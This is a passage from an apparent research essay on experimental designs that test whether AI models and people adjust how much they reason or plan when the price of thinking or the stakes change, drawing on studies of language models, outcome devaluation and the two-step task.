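A new price helps separate the controllers only if they respond to it differently. A price of 5 distinguishes only the fixed rule, because the straight line and both comparisons all stop immediately. A price of 3 separates the line from the comparisons, since the line gives zero steps while the comparisons still take 5.1. Prices of 0.5 and 2 distinguish only the fixed rule, because the line passes through the best budgets at both. A change in benefit can also fail to separate controllers. With k = 0.05, a fresh-benefit comparison takes 18.3 steps and the price-indexed rule takes 18.4, even though the price-indexed rule has not responded to the change.

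Even new prices are weak tests if they fall within the training range, because the straight line stays close to the best budgets throughout that range. The system can do well there by interpolating between what it learned at neighbouring prices. Extrapolation beyond the range is a stronger test because the rivals' predictions diverge there.

Most controls on reasoning length have had only the easier test, at settings within the range used in training. *e1* (Kleinman, Trager and colleagues, 2025) trained models to follow an effort setting between 0.2 and 1, then evaluated them over the same range. After training on mathematics, the setting also worked on law-school admission questions, but that tested a new subject at familiar settings. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash likewise learned from a limited set of effort numbers and accepts the values in between.

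*ROI-Reasoning* (2026) trains a model to divide one allowance of tokens among several problems. The tests include a tighter allowance of 512 tokens and larger ones of 2,048 and 4,096, none of which occurred in training. At the larger allowances, the model trained with the full method scored about 6 to 9 percentage points higher than one trained with only the first stage. This is good evidence that the training helps at new allowances, but it doesn't show whether the model changed its token use as a comparison of costs and benefits would require, because one model can outscore another while both misjudge the new allowance.

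Experimenters should also vary prices from one task to the next, so that the system cannot memorise which option is cheap. Qian and colleagues draw new tool prices for every task. They also found that models chose better when the price differences between paths were larger. A system that does not respond to a small price change may therefore respond to a large one, so it makes sense to start with changes of tenfold or more.

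### Making the predictions first

Experimenters need to write down their predictions before they change the price. Any budget that falls steadily as the price rises is consistent with some benefit curve, so an experimenter who fits the curve afterwards can always make the system look optimal.

The experimenter can solve this by measuring the curve separately, both interrupting the system after set numbers of steps to require an answer and making it continue past the point where it would have stopped. Any error in the measurement will carry over into the prediction. If the measurement places k between 0.08 and 0.12, a comparison should take between 34 and 46 steps at a price of 0.1. That range is wide, but it is well above the 26.7 steps that the price-indexed rule predicts.

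A stored-benefit comparison will miss these figures if it has stored the wrong curve. Whatever its curve, though, doubling the stakes must have exactly the same effect as halving the price, because comparing twice the stored gain per step with 1 is the same as comparing the original gain with 0.5. The price-indexed rule fails this test, taking 18.4 steps when the stakes are doubled and 23.0 when the price is halved. A fixed rule passes because it responds to neither change, and a rule indexed to the ratio of stakes to price also passes, so this check should be used alongside the others.

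### Measuring steps as well as reward

Rewards are more informative at a held-out price than at familiar prices, but still much less informative than steps. At a price of 0.1, the comparisons earn 95.1 points on average and the straight line earns 93.9. Detecting that difference would take roughly 1,200 questions for each controller, compared with more than 100,000 at a price of 1. The budgets differ by 12.4 steps, which would take only a handful of questions to detect. Similarly, Ding and colleagues' adaptive agent behaved quite differently from the one that always checked first, yet its average reward was only 3.5% higher.

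Ranking systems by cost alone can even put them in the wrong order. On the shorter tasks in CostBench, Qwen3-32B had a lower average excess cost than Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.108 versus 0.312), but it followed the cheapest path exactly in only 34% of tasks, while Gemini did so in 84%. Most of Gemini's excess came from redundant calls, and when Qian and colleagues excluded runs with such calls, its average excess cost fell to 0.015.

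A system can also score well by accident, as when a fixed rule passes the test that doubles stakes and price together. In one version of Fan and colleagues' exam, the easiest questions came first and carried the most points, so working through the exam in order was close to the best strategy. When the researchers put the hardest questions first without changing what each question was worth, the scores of two DeepSeek models fell by 16 to 19 points on average. The researchers could explain the drop because they had recorded the order in which the models worked and the tokens spent on each question.

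For systems with an effort setting, experimenters need to record both the effort requested and the length of the output. *Beam Model Technical Report* plots success on a coding benchmark against requested effort and, separately, against output length. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's output on two coding benchmarks grew with every increase in effort, but its success rate levelled off in places and sometimes dipped. An experimenter who looked only at success might wrongly conclude that the model had not responded to some of the increases.

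The experimenter must count every kind of step. Some models do part of their reasoning in internal updates that produce no text, and *Dynamic K-Head* (2026) gives the example of a model that selected a single such update and then wrote out three steps of calculation in ordinary tokens. It used 31 units of computation in total, but counting only internal updates would have given one. After a price rise, a system might similarly move its thinking to steps the experimenter isn't counting. The experimenter should predict this shift if the price applies to only one kind of step, because it is then a sensible response. The total has to fall if the price applies to every kind.

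Finally, any limit on steps has to be well above the largest predicted budget. With a limit of 25, the price-indexed rule and both comparisons would all stop at 25 when the price fell to 0.1, and the test could distinguish only the fixed rule from the others. *Value-Conditioned Proposal Acquisition for Test-Time Reasoning* (2026), which examines whether a price per token controls a system's actual cost as predicted, allows up to 40,960 generated tokens and 13 model calls per problem. It also uses the same three random seeds in every condition for its final controller. Reusing questions and seeds removes much of the variation between questions from the comparison, so a modest change in budget is easier to see.

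## How must the controller learn of the new price, and what does a failure to respond mean?

The predictions so far assume that the system can tell what a step now costs. An experimenter can state the price in the input, for example by adding "each reasoning step costs 2 points" to a language model's prompt. Another option is to deduct the charge from the system's score, so that the system can learn the price from feedback over repeated trials. A third is to retrain the system under the new price and then measure how long it thinks.

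All three routes can produce the same graph, in which thinking falls as the price rises. But if retraining produced the graph, the controller may not have compared costs and benefits at all. Training may simply have strengthened whatever lengths scored well at the new price. For example, if an experimenter trains a separate fixed rule at each of ten prices, the ten budgets will lie on the curve n = 10 ln(5/c) from the running example, although none of the rules responds to a price. If the experimenter instead states the price and leaves the network's weights unchanged, the trained controller has to work out its own budget from the stated price on the first question.

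Feedback can either inform a system of the new price or retrain it, and the speed of the response shows which. Suppose the price of a step rises from 1 to 2 points, with a right answer still worth 100. The best budget falls from 16.1 steps to 9.2, but a learner that tried both budgets would need more than 600 questions at each before the difference in average score reached two standard errors. So if a system moves to about nine steps within two or three questions, it is very unlikely to have discovered from its scores that nine is better. It probably inferred the price from the deductions and applied a rule or a comparison that it already had. A gradual change over hundreds of questions is a form of retraining.

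A language model's weights usually stay fixed while people use it. Feedback can then reach it only through its prompt, which must include the earlier questions, the steps taken and the points deducted. If each question starts a new conversation, the model gets no feedback, however many questions the experimenter asks. It helps to show the deduction separately from the points for the answer. From "16 steps, 32 points deducted", the model can work out after one question that the price is two points per step.

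Only a stated price, or a very fast response to feedback, therefore tests the trained controller itself.

### Changes before and after a policy is chosen

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, make a similar distinction in a more general setting. They define agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their policy (their rules for choosing actions based on the information available) if their actions affected the world differently. They therefore have to specify when a system gets the chance to adapt. If the world changes before the agent chooses its policy, the agent knows about the change and can choose accordingly. If the change comes later, the agent keeps the policy it has, even if that policy no longer makes sense.

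Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, and a quarter of the time the mouse slides the opposite way. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand square otherwise, so a mouse that goes right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If the experimenter reverses the odds, so that the cheese is on the right only one time in ten, a mouse that knows this goes left and still gets the cheese 70% of the time, while a mouse that doesn't know goes right and gets it 30% of the time.

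The mouse can learn of the change through repeated trials. If the experimenter keeps the new odds in place and looks at the mouse's choices once they have settled, the change counts as one made before the policy was chosen. If the experimenter moves the cheese on a single trial after the mouse's choices have settled, the change comes after the policy was chosen, because the mouse can adapt only to earlier trials. Running the wrong way on that trial doesn't show that the mouse doesn't care where the cheese is. Similarly, a model's failure to respond to a price it had no way of learning doesn't show that the model follows a fixed rule.

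The thermostat is a harder case. Suppose someone alters a heater so that it cools the room instead. An existing thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, but if the designers had known about the alteration, they would probably have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat adapts only when considered together with the process that created it. They take the same view of reinforcement learning. Most trained systems have a frozen policy that would change only if someone retrained them, so it is the training process that adapts.

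That remark applies less clearly to a language model. Its weights are frozen, but a sentence in the prompt can change how it handles a question. Kenton and colleagues observe that it is easy to tell people about a change in the consequences of their actions, and it is now easy to tell a language model too. Whether the policy is set before or after the price is stated depends on what we mean by the policy. If we mean the whole mapping from prompts to outputs, training set it before the price was stated, and the price is one more input. If we mean the amount of computation to use on this question, the model sets it after receiving the price.

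The test is whether the trained model can adjust its computation budget to a new price itself, rather than needing its designers to make the adjustment, as a thermostat does. Training on many prices could have stored a budget for each one, so the stated price should also be one that was held out of training.

### A metacontroller trained separately at each price

Hamrick, Ballard and colleagues (2017), in *Metacontrol for Adaptive Imagination-Based Optimization*, built a system whose amount of thinking followed the price closely. It had to steer a simulated spaceship past up to five planets to a target, with only one burst of thrust. Before firing, the system could test a proposed thrust in an internal simulation and revise it. It could take up to ten of these "ponder steps", and a network called the manager decided after each one whether to ponder again or fire. The researchers used reinforcement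 learning to train the manager to minimise the ship's error plus a price for every ponder step.

With an accurate simulation, the manager took fewer ponder steps on average as the charge rose. The average stayed close to the number of steps that gave the lowest total cost among comparison systems that always took a fixed number. At each price, the manager also pondered more on harder scenes. Its total cost was typically 11% below that of the best comparison system when both used a learned simulation, and 15% below when both used an exact one.

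The researchers trained the metacontroller separately at a charge of zero and at each of 20 other charges between 0.00004 and 0.4, choosing learning rates for each. The manager's inputs included the target, the scene and the history of proposed thrusts and simulated results, but not the charge, so multiplying the charge by a hundred after training would not have changed its decisions.

The manager could still adjust to each scene, because the history showed how close the latest simulated thrust came to the target. A rule such as "fire once the predicted miss is small enough" would produce that behavior, and training would set the threshold at each price. The graph of ponder steps against price therefore describes several controllers, any of which could be following a fixed rule.

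Retraining changed both the manager's stopping rule and the network that proposed thrusts, so each price may have had its own benefit curve. The training objective also rewarded the manager for being somewhat unpredictable, to keep it from settling too early on never pondering. The researchers think this is why it sometimes pondered too much at high prices, where firing immediately would have been best.

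Language models have a close parallel. *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025) describes a procedure for deriving a family of models from one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, each with a different balance between accuracy and token use. A single coefficient in the training objective sets the balance. Someone who faces a higher price can switch to a model in the family that uses fewer tokens, but this doesn't require any of the models to respond to a price.

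### People who each learned one price

People, too, can adapt without comparing costs and benefits. In *Have I done enough planning or should I plan more?* (He, Jain and Lieder, 2022), 208 people planned a spider's route through a maze. Each location hid a gain or a loss that a person could reveal with a click, so the clicks made the steps of planning visible. The researchers charged 1 or 5 points per click. The hidden values ranged from −1,000 to 100 in the high-variance groups and from −6 to 6 in the low-variance groups. The researchers assigned 52 people to each of the four combinations of charge and variance, and each person planned 35 routes.

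| Average clicks per route | Click costs 1 | Click costs 5 |
|---|---|---|
| High variance | 5.69 | 5.58 |
| Low variance | 2.59 | 0.64 |

A rough calculation explains the pattern. Suppose two routes look equally good, and a click reveals one location on one of them. In the high-variance groups, the click is worth 160 points on average, mainly because it may reveal the loss of 1,000 in time to avoid it, so a charge of 5 deters hardly more than a charge of 1. In the low-variance groups, the same click is worth 2 points, so it is worth making at a charge of 1 but not at 5.

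These differences developed gradually over the 35 routes, as the average number of clicks rose in both high-variance groups and fell in both low-variance groups. The researchers analysed 193 people, leaving out 15 who never clicked, although never clicking may have been sensible where clicks cost 5 and revealed little. Among those analysed, 78 showed a statistically clear change in the expected direction and 25 in the opposite direction. The other 90 showed no clear trend, which could mean that they failed to learn or that they started near a suitable number of clicks.

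He, Jain and Lieder then compared eight models of how people learned. In half of them, called policy-gradient models, the learner tries different ways of planning and shifts towards those that earn more after click charges. In the other half, the learner learns to predict the value of each possible click and usually chooses the click with the highest prediction. Policy-gradient models best described 137 of the 193 people. The best single model, which had an 88% probability of describing more people than any other, also included an internal reward for clicks that led to a better plan. That reward measures the benefit of planning, but only after the click, and it affects later habits rather than the current decision.

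He and Lieder (2023) weakened the evidence for this mechanism in *What are the mechanisms underlying metacognitive learning?*, where they fitted 86 models to these data and to data from another planning experiment. They estimated that, among people in the click-cost experiment whose planning clearly changed, policy-gradient models best described 50% and value-predicting models 40%. They also tested whether people work out what they would earn by stopping now, as an explicit comparison requires. Across both experiments, models without this calculation best described about 70% of learners. Since different mechanisms can produce similar behaviour, these percentages are only modest evidence of which mechanisms people used.

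Even a clear winner would not have settled the question, because each person saw only one price. The four groups resemble four of Hamrick's training runs. If the researchers had announced after the 35th route that clicks would now cost 1 instead of 5, people in the low-variance group who compared costs and benefits could have clicked more on the next route, while those who had only learned a habit of rarely clicking would have needed to learn again.

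### The system may not know the price

A system following a fixed rule would keep taking 16 steps after an experimenter changed the price, but so might a system that can compare costs and benefits.

The simplest explanation for a failure to respond is that the controller's inputs don't include the price. A company's price per token appears on the customer's bill but usually not in the model's prompt. The penalty in a training objective is usually missing from the input too. An experimenter can check the list of inputs to a small network such as Hamrick's manager. For a language model, the experimenter can add the price and a running total of charges to the prompt as a control, then repeat the test with the same questions.

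*APEX-Accounting* (2026), a test of AI systems on accounting tasks, converts a dollar spending limit into tokens and states the number in the prompt. Grok-4.5 with a $5 limit, for example, gets 1,041,660 tokens. The test also shows the system how many tokens remain at each step. A price test could present the price in the same way. If the system starts responding once it has this information, it failed to respond earlier only because it didn't know the price.

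A number in the prompt may still have no effect. In one experiment, Kleinman and colleagues expressed the effort setting as a number of "points". A model trained with a small length penalty used about the same number of tokens however many points the prompt gave. But when they trained a model on a similar prompt with the reward they had designed for effort control, token use rose with the points. The prompt could therefore convey the effort setting, and the results differed because only the second kind of training gave the model a reason to use it.

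A model may also misunderstand the statement. He, Jain and Lieder made people pass a quiz on the instructions before starting, and a language model can take one too. The experimenter might ask what 12 steps would cost, and then whether a plan with 10 steps and an 80% chance of a right answer earns more on average than one with 20 steps and a 90% chance. At a price of 2, the shorter plan earns 60 points on average and the longer one 50. At a price of 0.5, the shorter plan earns 75 and the longer one 80. The quiz should be in a separate conversation so that it doesn't coach the model. If the model passes and still takes 16 steps at every price, it understands the price but does not apply it to its own thinking.

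Experimenters should also check whether the model can keep track of the unit being priced. A model may have a poor idea of how many tokens it has written, so it may understand "0.01 points per token" correctly but be unable to make much use of it. Charging for numbered steps, which the model can count, removes that difficulty.

### The system may not know what thinking would gain

A system can have the exact price but no estimate of how much another ten steps would improve its answer. It then has nothing to compare the price with, so keeping to its usual number of steps is a reasonable fallback.

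A control for whether the system fails to respond because it cannot estimate the benefit of thinking is to state that benefit in the prompt. In the running example, the prompt could say that the chance of a right answer is 50% with no steps, 82% after 10, 93% after 20, 98% after 30 and 99% after 40. If the system must choose one of these five budgets, the best choice is 20 steps at a price of 1, 10 steps at a price of 2 and 40 steps at a price of 0.05. A system that ignored the price before but now makes these choices can compare costs and benefits, but lacked an estimate of the benefit. The coding agents in Ding and colleagues' experiment followed this pattern.

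Success with a supplied curve is a weaker result than success without one, because the experimenter has already estimated the benefit. The system might only be doing simple arithmetic with numbers that describe its own performance. To test how well it can estimate the benefit unaided, the experimenter can ask it to predict its accuracy after each number of steps and compare the predictions with measured results.

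The supplied figures must come from the same system on the same kind of question. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026) reports tests in which researchers cut off models' reasoning at set limits, from 0 to 28,000 tokens. No single limit suited every model, and on some tasks extra reasoning made a model's results worse. A system given another model's figures could compare costs and benefits perfectly and still choose a bad token budget.

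The experimenter also cannot infer the curve from what the system chooses to spend. In *APEX-Accounting*, hard tasks use more tokens and still score lower, so the amount spent on a task probably depends on its difficulty. A graph of score against spending could therefore slope downwards even if extra thinking helped on every task.

### The system may be unable to control its length

A system doesn't benefit from choosing a thinking budget if it can't keep to it. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to limit its thinking to a given number of tokens. It used 433 tokens when asked for 256, and 735 when asked for 1,024, so quadrupling the requested budget made its thinking only 1.7 times as long. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* likewise concludes that an explicit token budget in the prompt does not reliably limit reasoning.

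A system can choose its thinking budget well but seem to respond weakly to price because it controls the length of its thinking poorly. When the price falls from 1 to 0.1 in the running example, the best budget rises 2.4-fold, from 16.1 to 39.1 steps. If a system chose these budgets correctly but compressed its lengths as Qwen3-8B did, its thinking would grow by only about 40%. An experimenter might mistake this for a crude price-indexed rule.

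The first control is to leave out the price and ask for particular lengths. A graph of actual against requested length shows how large a response the system can make. If it can't produce 39 steps on request, its failure to produce them at a low price isn't evidence about how it weighs costs and benefits.

The experimenter can also control when the system stops reasoning. The system reads the price and names a budget, and the experimenter makes it reason for exactly that long. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* describes a way to enforce the upper limit, in which software inserts the marker that ends the reasoning and the model then writes its answer. The experimenter can similarly prevent the system from stopping early. If the named budgets follow the price but the unassisted lengths do not, the system can choose a length but cannot carry out the choice. However, budgets that follow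 the price don't show that the system's ordinary controller weighs costs and benefits, because the part of the model that names a budget may have little to do with whatever normally ends its reasoning.

When testing agents, which act as well as reason, the experimenter should check how much computation went to reasoning and how much to actions. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) reports that agents with their reasoning switched off compensated by taking longer sequences of actions. An agent might respond to a higher price on reasoning in the same way. Its total computation could then stay the same, and an experimenter who recorded only the total would miss a large response.

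### The price may make too little difference

Sometimes the best budget hardly depends on the price. The high-variance groups in the spider experiment clicked about as often at a charge of 5 as at a charge of 1, which was right because planning was worth far more than either charge. If the researchers had run only those two groups, without the low-variance groups as a control, they could have concluded that people ignore the price of planning.

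At the opposite extreme, where extra thinking doesn't improve accuracy, doubling the price should also have no effect, because the best policy is to stop as soon as possible at any price above zero. Verma found something close to this in Qwen3-8B, whose accuracy barely changed with the length of its reasoning.

In other cases the best budget changes, but payoffs vary so little near their maximum that a system loses little by keeping its old budget. Kenton and colleagues' mouse is the limiting case. If the ice sends it the wrong way half the time, left and right are equally good wherever the cheese is, so the mouse loses nothing by keeping its old habit.

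The experimenter can rule out these explanations by choosing prices at which keeping the old budget would lose many points. At a price of 10 points per step, the best choice is to answer immediately, which earns 50 points on average. The old budget of 16.1 steps gives a 90% chance of a right answer but costs 161 points, for an average of −71. If a system has understood the price and can stop when asked, but still gives up 121 points per question, the loss is too large to explain as carelessness about a trivial difference. This price would not distinguish a system that follows a price-indexed rule from one that compares costs and benefits, but the aim here is only to find out whether the price has any effect.

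### The system may have a cost of its own

The stated price may also be only part of what thinking costs the system. He and Lieder found that people in the low-variance groups ended up planning less than the optimal strategy calls for at the stated charges. They suggest that planning has a mental cost on top of the charge for clicking.

A model trained under a length penalty might have something similar, if it kept the old penalty as a cost and added any new price to it. Suppose it always adds 1 point per step to the stated price. When the stated price falls from 1 to 0.1, the total falls only from 2 to 1.1, and the model's budget rises from 9.2 steps to 15.1. Without the extra cost, the budget would have risen from 16.1 to 39.1. The model correctly weighs benefits against the total cost it uses, but its response to the stated price looks weak.

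To detect such a cost, the experimenter can set the stated price to zero and tell the system. A system with no other cost should then think up to its limit. A system that adds its own cost of one point per step stops after 16.1 steps, but so does one following a fixed rule learned in training at a price of 1. The experimenter can tell these two apart by doubling the stakes, because the system with the extra cost then stops after 23.0 steps, while the one with the fixed rule still stops after 16.1.

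## What have tests of this kind shown about people and animals?

Animal psychologists have long used a test with the same logic, called outcome devaluation. They train an animal to perform an action, change the value of the outcome, and see whether the animal behaves differently before it has any new experience of the action. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson did this with rats in the early 1980s. A price shift changes the cost of a computation instead of the value of an outcome.

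### Outcome devaluation

Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, describe a common version. An animal learns to press two levers, which deliver food pellets of different flavours. The experimenter then pairs one flavour with illness, away from the levers. When the animal is allowed to press again, neither lever delivers food, so it can't learn from the results. If it presses to get a particular pellet, it should now prefer the lever for the flavour that wasn't paired with illness. If it presses only because pressing has been rewarded before, it should press both equally, since pressing has never led to anything bad. Having two levers lets the experimenter distinguish a change in preference from a general loss of appetite, which would reduce pressing on both.

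Animals usually pass this test early in training. After long training, under some conditions, they keep pressing for the devalued food. Psychologists concluded that actions start out goal-directed and can become habits. Later researchers matched these to two kinds of reinforcement learning. A model-based learner plans by predicting the specific results of each action. A model-free learner stores only how much reward each action has brought, so its choices change only after new experience. The finding that the two kinds of behaviour depend on different brain regions seemed to support the match.

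Critics doubt that insensitivity to devaluation always means habit. It is as hard to interpret as a language model's failure to respond to a new price. The animal may have learned to avoid the food in one place without connecting this to the levers. It may also plan whole sequences of actions and carry them out without checking each one, a possibility that Akam and colleagues note for people. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues call the match between habits and model-free learning tenuous, partly because model-free learning still adjusts actions according to past reward. A habit might instead grow through repetition alone. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* (2025) describes such a bias, which needs only a counter that goes up by one with each repetition. An observer could mistake the growing bias for a decision that planning was no longer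 worth the effort.

Insensitivity to the food's loss of value could result from weighing the costs and benefits of planning. With practice, stored values become accurate and planning adds little, so a controller that compared the benefit of planning with its cost would stop planning. *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2018) reviews models that explain habits in this way. Such a controller would fail the devaluation test only if its estimate of what planning would add dated from before the food lost its value, which would make it a stored-benefit comparison with an outdated estimate.

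### The two-step task

A devaluation test yields only a few informative choices per animal, so researchers looked for a task that would separate planning from habit over many trials. Nathaniel Daw and colleagues published the most popular such task, the two-step task, in 2011. On each trial, a person first chooses between two actions, A and B. Action A leads to state *a* on 70% of trials and to state *b* on the other 30%, while B does the reverse. In either state, the person chooses again and may win a reward. The chances of winning drift slowly between 25% and 75%.

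The two kinds of learner respond differently to a reward after a rare transition. Suppose a person chooses A, lands unexpectedly in *b* and wins. A model-free learner credits A and tends to choose it again. A planner infers that *b* is now a good place to be and switches to B, which usually leads there. People who plan therefore repeat a rewarded first choice if the transition was common but switch if it was rare.

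People show a mixture of the two patterns. Researchers usually summarise the mixture by fitting a weight between 0 (purely model-free choices) and 1 (pure planning).

Akam and colleagues simulated both learners on this task and found that planning brought no extra reward. With the best settings for each, the planner won on 55.7% of trials and the model-free learner on 55.8%, compared with 50% for random choices. Animals tend to give up on a demanding strategy that brings so little, so the researchers simulated a version with larger differences between good and bad choices. In this version, common transitions happen 80% of the time, and there is no second choice. One state gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the two swap every 50 trials. The planner won on 64.9% of trials and the model-free learner on 59.4%.

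### Habits that look like planning

The new version also made it easier to mistake a habit for planning, because even the ordinary model-free learner now showed the planner's signature. When this learner strongly prefers an action, that action is usually correct, and correct actions lead to more rewarded common transitions and more unrewarded rare ones. The learner therefore often repeats its choice after such trials, but only because it already preferred that choice. Akam and colleagues removed this false signature by adding a term to the analysis for whether the choice was correct.

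Their correction does not help with a learner that treats the last reward as a cue. This learner has a fixed response to each combination of state and result. It chooses A after a reward in *a* or no reward in *b*, and B after a reward in *b* or no reward in *a*. It can learn these responses by model-free learning, without having to predict where an action leads. The table shows what each strategy favours after a trial on which it chose A.

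| Result of choosing A | Model-free learner | Planner | Reward as a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common transition to *a*, reward | A | A | A |
| Rare transition to *b*, reward | A | B | B |
| Common transition to *a*, no reward | B | B | B |
| Rare transition to *b*, no reward | B | A | A |

The last two columns are identical. The responses also keep working when the good and bad states swap, so the learner adapts without learning anything new. Whichever state is better, the last trial indicates the right action 80% of the time, and following it wins on about 60% of trials, slightly better than the ordinary model-free learner.

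An analysis of several past trials can detect this strategy, because only the most recent trial affects its choices. Akam and colleagues then simulated a more successful strategy, which uses the whole history of rewards to estimate which state currently gives more reward, and always makes the same choice when it favors the same state. It earned about as much reward as the planner, and its choices depended on past trials in much the same way. The researchers could still tell the two apart by checking which model fitted the data better, but they had ten simulated sessions of 10,000 trials, while a person typically completes about 200 trials.

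A price-indexed rule works by the same trick, with prices as the cues and budgets as the fixed responses.

As a remedy, Akam and colleagues suggest reversing the transition probabilities from time to time, so that A commonly leads to *b* and B to *a*. After a reward in *a*, a planner that has noticed the reversal chooses B, while the fixed response is still to choose A. A strategy of fixed responses could cope only by tracking combinations of where rewards occurred and which actions led where, which would make it much more complicated.

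Akam, Rodrigues-Vaz and colleagues built this version for mice in *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* (2021). The animals poked their noses into ports for water, and 17 of them completed about 230,000 trials after training. They behaved very differently when the transition probabilities never changed, which suggests that the two versions draw on different strategies. With reversals, mice tended to repeat a choice after a common transition. A planner that keeps updating its estimate of the transitions also does this, because a common transition confirms that the action leads where the planner expected. A simulated model-free learner showed little of this tendency.

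However, the model that best fit the mice's behavior combined planning with model-free learning and several other tendencies, such as repeating old choices. The mice also took many trials to adjust to a reversal, which they could discover only from the results of their choices. Either planning or model-free learning could have produced this gradual adjustment, so the adjustment alone does not distinguish between them. The same is true when an AI system has to learn prices from feedback.

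### Changing the reward or changing the route

Some strategies store more than a fixed response but less than a planner needs. Suppose a person learns that the left door leads through one room to a box with 10 coins, and the right door leads through another room to a box with 1 coin. The person might store only which box each door eventually leads to. Researchers call this kind of predictive map a successor representation. To choose a door, the person combines the map with the current contents of the boxes.

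In a reward revaluation test, the experimenter puts the person directly into the right-hand room, where the box now holds 20 coins. Back at the entrance, someone with the stored map chooses the right-hand door at once, because the map links that door to the box. A model-free learner still chooses the left-hand door, which has led to more coins in the past.

In a transition revaluation test, the boxes keep their original contents but the experimenter swaps the passages leading out of the two rooms. The person starts inside each room and finds that the left-hand room now leads to the single coin. A planner combines this with knowing that the left door opens into the left-hand room, and so chooses the door on the right. A person relying on the stored map chooses the left door, because the map still links it to the 10 coins until the person walks the whole route again. Momennejad and Russek (2017)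 gave people both kinds of test and found that they adjusted more readily to changed rewards than to changed transitions. This suggests that people rely partly on stored predictions even when they seem to be planning.

A stored-benefit comparison likewise passes tests that change the price or the stakes, which resemble reward revaluation, but fails tests that make thinking less productive on familiar-looking questions, which resemble transition revaluation.

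### Do people plan more when planning pays?

A person can plan without weighing whether planning is worth the effort. To test whether people weigh this, researchers need to change what planning requires or how much people gain from it. The requirement is usually mental effort, which nobody can set exactly but which appears to be real. Kool and colleagues describe an experiment in which people had to hold two numbers in mind during some trials of the two-step task. On those trials, their choices showed virtually no planning.

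Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016), in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, changed the benefit of planning. They confirmed in simulations that planning brings no extra reward in the original two-step task, and identified five features responsible, including the rare transitions and the all-or-nothing rewards. They then designed a task without those features. Each trial starts on one of two screens, each showing a different pair of spaceships. On both screens, one ship always flies to a red planet and the other to a purple one. The number of points on each planet changes gradually. Someone who plans can find many points on the red planet and then choose the ship that flies there on either screen, whereas a model-free learner has to learn about each screen separately.

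The median planning weight was 0.27 among the 197 people analysed on the original task and 0.48 among the 184 on the new one. People who planned more also earned more on the new task, with a correlation of 0.55, but not reliably more on the original. On average, then, people planned more on the task where planning earned them more. But the new task also had negative rewards and predictable transitions, and Kool and colleagues acknowledge that either might have prompted more planning through a simple heuristic. For example, people who plan whenever they might lose points would produce the same result without comparing the costs and benefits of planning.

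In *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems* (2017), Kool, Gershman and Cushman varied the stakes within each of two tasks. A cue at the start of every trial told people whether their points would be multiplied by five. Higher stakes led people to plan more on the task where planning earned more points, but not on the task where it gained them nothing. If people simply planned harder for larger prizes, they would have planned more on both tasks.

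This experiment is the closest equivalent in research on people to the stakes test for language models, and it includes a control in which planning has no benefit. The result is better explained by people comparing costs and benefits than by a general response to large prizes. Kool and colleagues propose that people learn from experience how much reward planning and habit each bring in a given task, and store the results as "controller values". This would avoid the regress of planning how much to plan. They do not think people estimate the benefit of planning afresh on each trial, and the result does not show that people do.

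Suppose someone earns 0.5 points more per trial by planning than by acting from habit, and the effort of planning feels as bad as losing 1 point. Planning is not worth the effort when points count once, but it is when they count five times, because the gain is then 2.5 points. If planning has earned nothing extra in the past, multiplying by five still gives zero. Comparing a stored estimate of planning's benefit with the effort it takes could therefore produce the whole pattern.

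A simpler process could also explain this result. Each person here saw both levels of stakes many times, unlike the people in the spider maze, who each saw one price. Someone could have learned by trial and error to plan after the high-stakes cue on the new task, where planning earned noticeably more points, but not on the original task, where it didn't. Behaviour on the first few high-stakes trials would help to rule this out, because a learned response to the cue would take time to appear.

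### Replications and harder cases

Bolenz, Profitt and colleagues (2022), in *Need for cognition does not account for individual differences in metacontrol*, found the stakes effect again in samples of 126 and 205 people, although some of the first sample had appeared in an earlier report. The Bayes factors show that the data were about 7 million times as probable with an effect as without one in the first sample, and 23 million times as probable in the second. People performed better, as well as planning more, when stakes were high. In the first sample, their earnings before the fivefold multiplication were 0.32 points per trial above the average available reward when stakes were low and 0.62 points above it when stakes were high.

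In some blocks of the first study, one pair of spaceships also swapped destinations every 6 to 14 trials, so people had to keep relearning the routes. They planned less in these blocks, but higher stakes still increased planning, with a Bayes factor of 19. Both studies confirm that people respond to stakes, but they used only the task in which planning increases reward. The evidence that people don't respond to stakes when planning is useless still comes from the 2017 experiment.

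People also vary widely around these averages. Bolenz and colleagues found that some participants planned about equally at both levels of stakes. Smid, Ganesan and colleagues (2023) report in *Neurocognitive basis of model-based decision making and its metacontrol in childhood* that, in their earlier work, children aged 5 to 11 clearly planned but did not reliably plan more when the stakes were higher. The ability to plan evidently doesn't guarantee the ability to adjust planning to its value.

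*When models matter* (Held, Lesage and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence of a stored setting. In its experiment, 140 students played the spaceship task. For the first 125 trials, one group usually saw a different screen from the one before, which makes planning more useful, while the other group usually saw the same screen again. Both groups then played an identical test phase of 125 trials, with equal numbers of repeats and changes. The average planning weight in the test phase was 0.79 for the first group and 0.67 for the second.

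A controller that estimated the benefit of planning from current conditions alone would have given planning the same weight in both groups. The carry-over is consistent with the controller using stored values, or simply with a habit of planning. But nobody told the students that conditions had changed, so even a controller that kept revising its estimate would have needed some trials to adjust. The effect was also modest, and a separate analysis of the students' choices found no reliable difference between the groups.

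There is also some doubt about whether the planning weight measures planning in this task. Held and colleagues note that people might generalise between the two screens without looking ahead. A person who thinks of the ships as "the red one" and "the purple one" could learn a single value for each colour and get a high weight without planning. Akam and colleagues raised the same worry about the two-step task, that people may divide up the situation differently from the experimenter.

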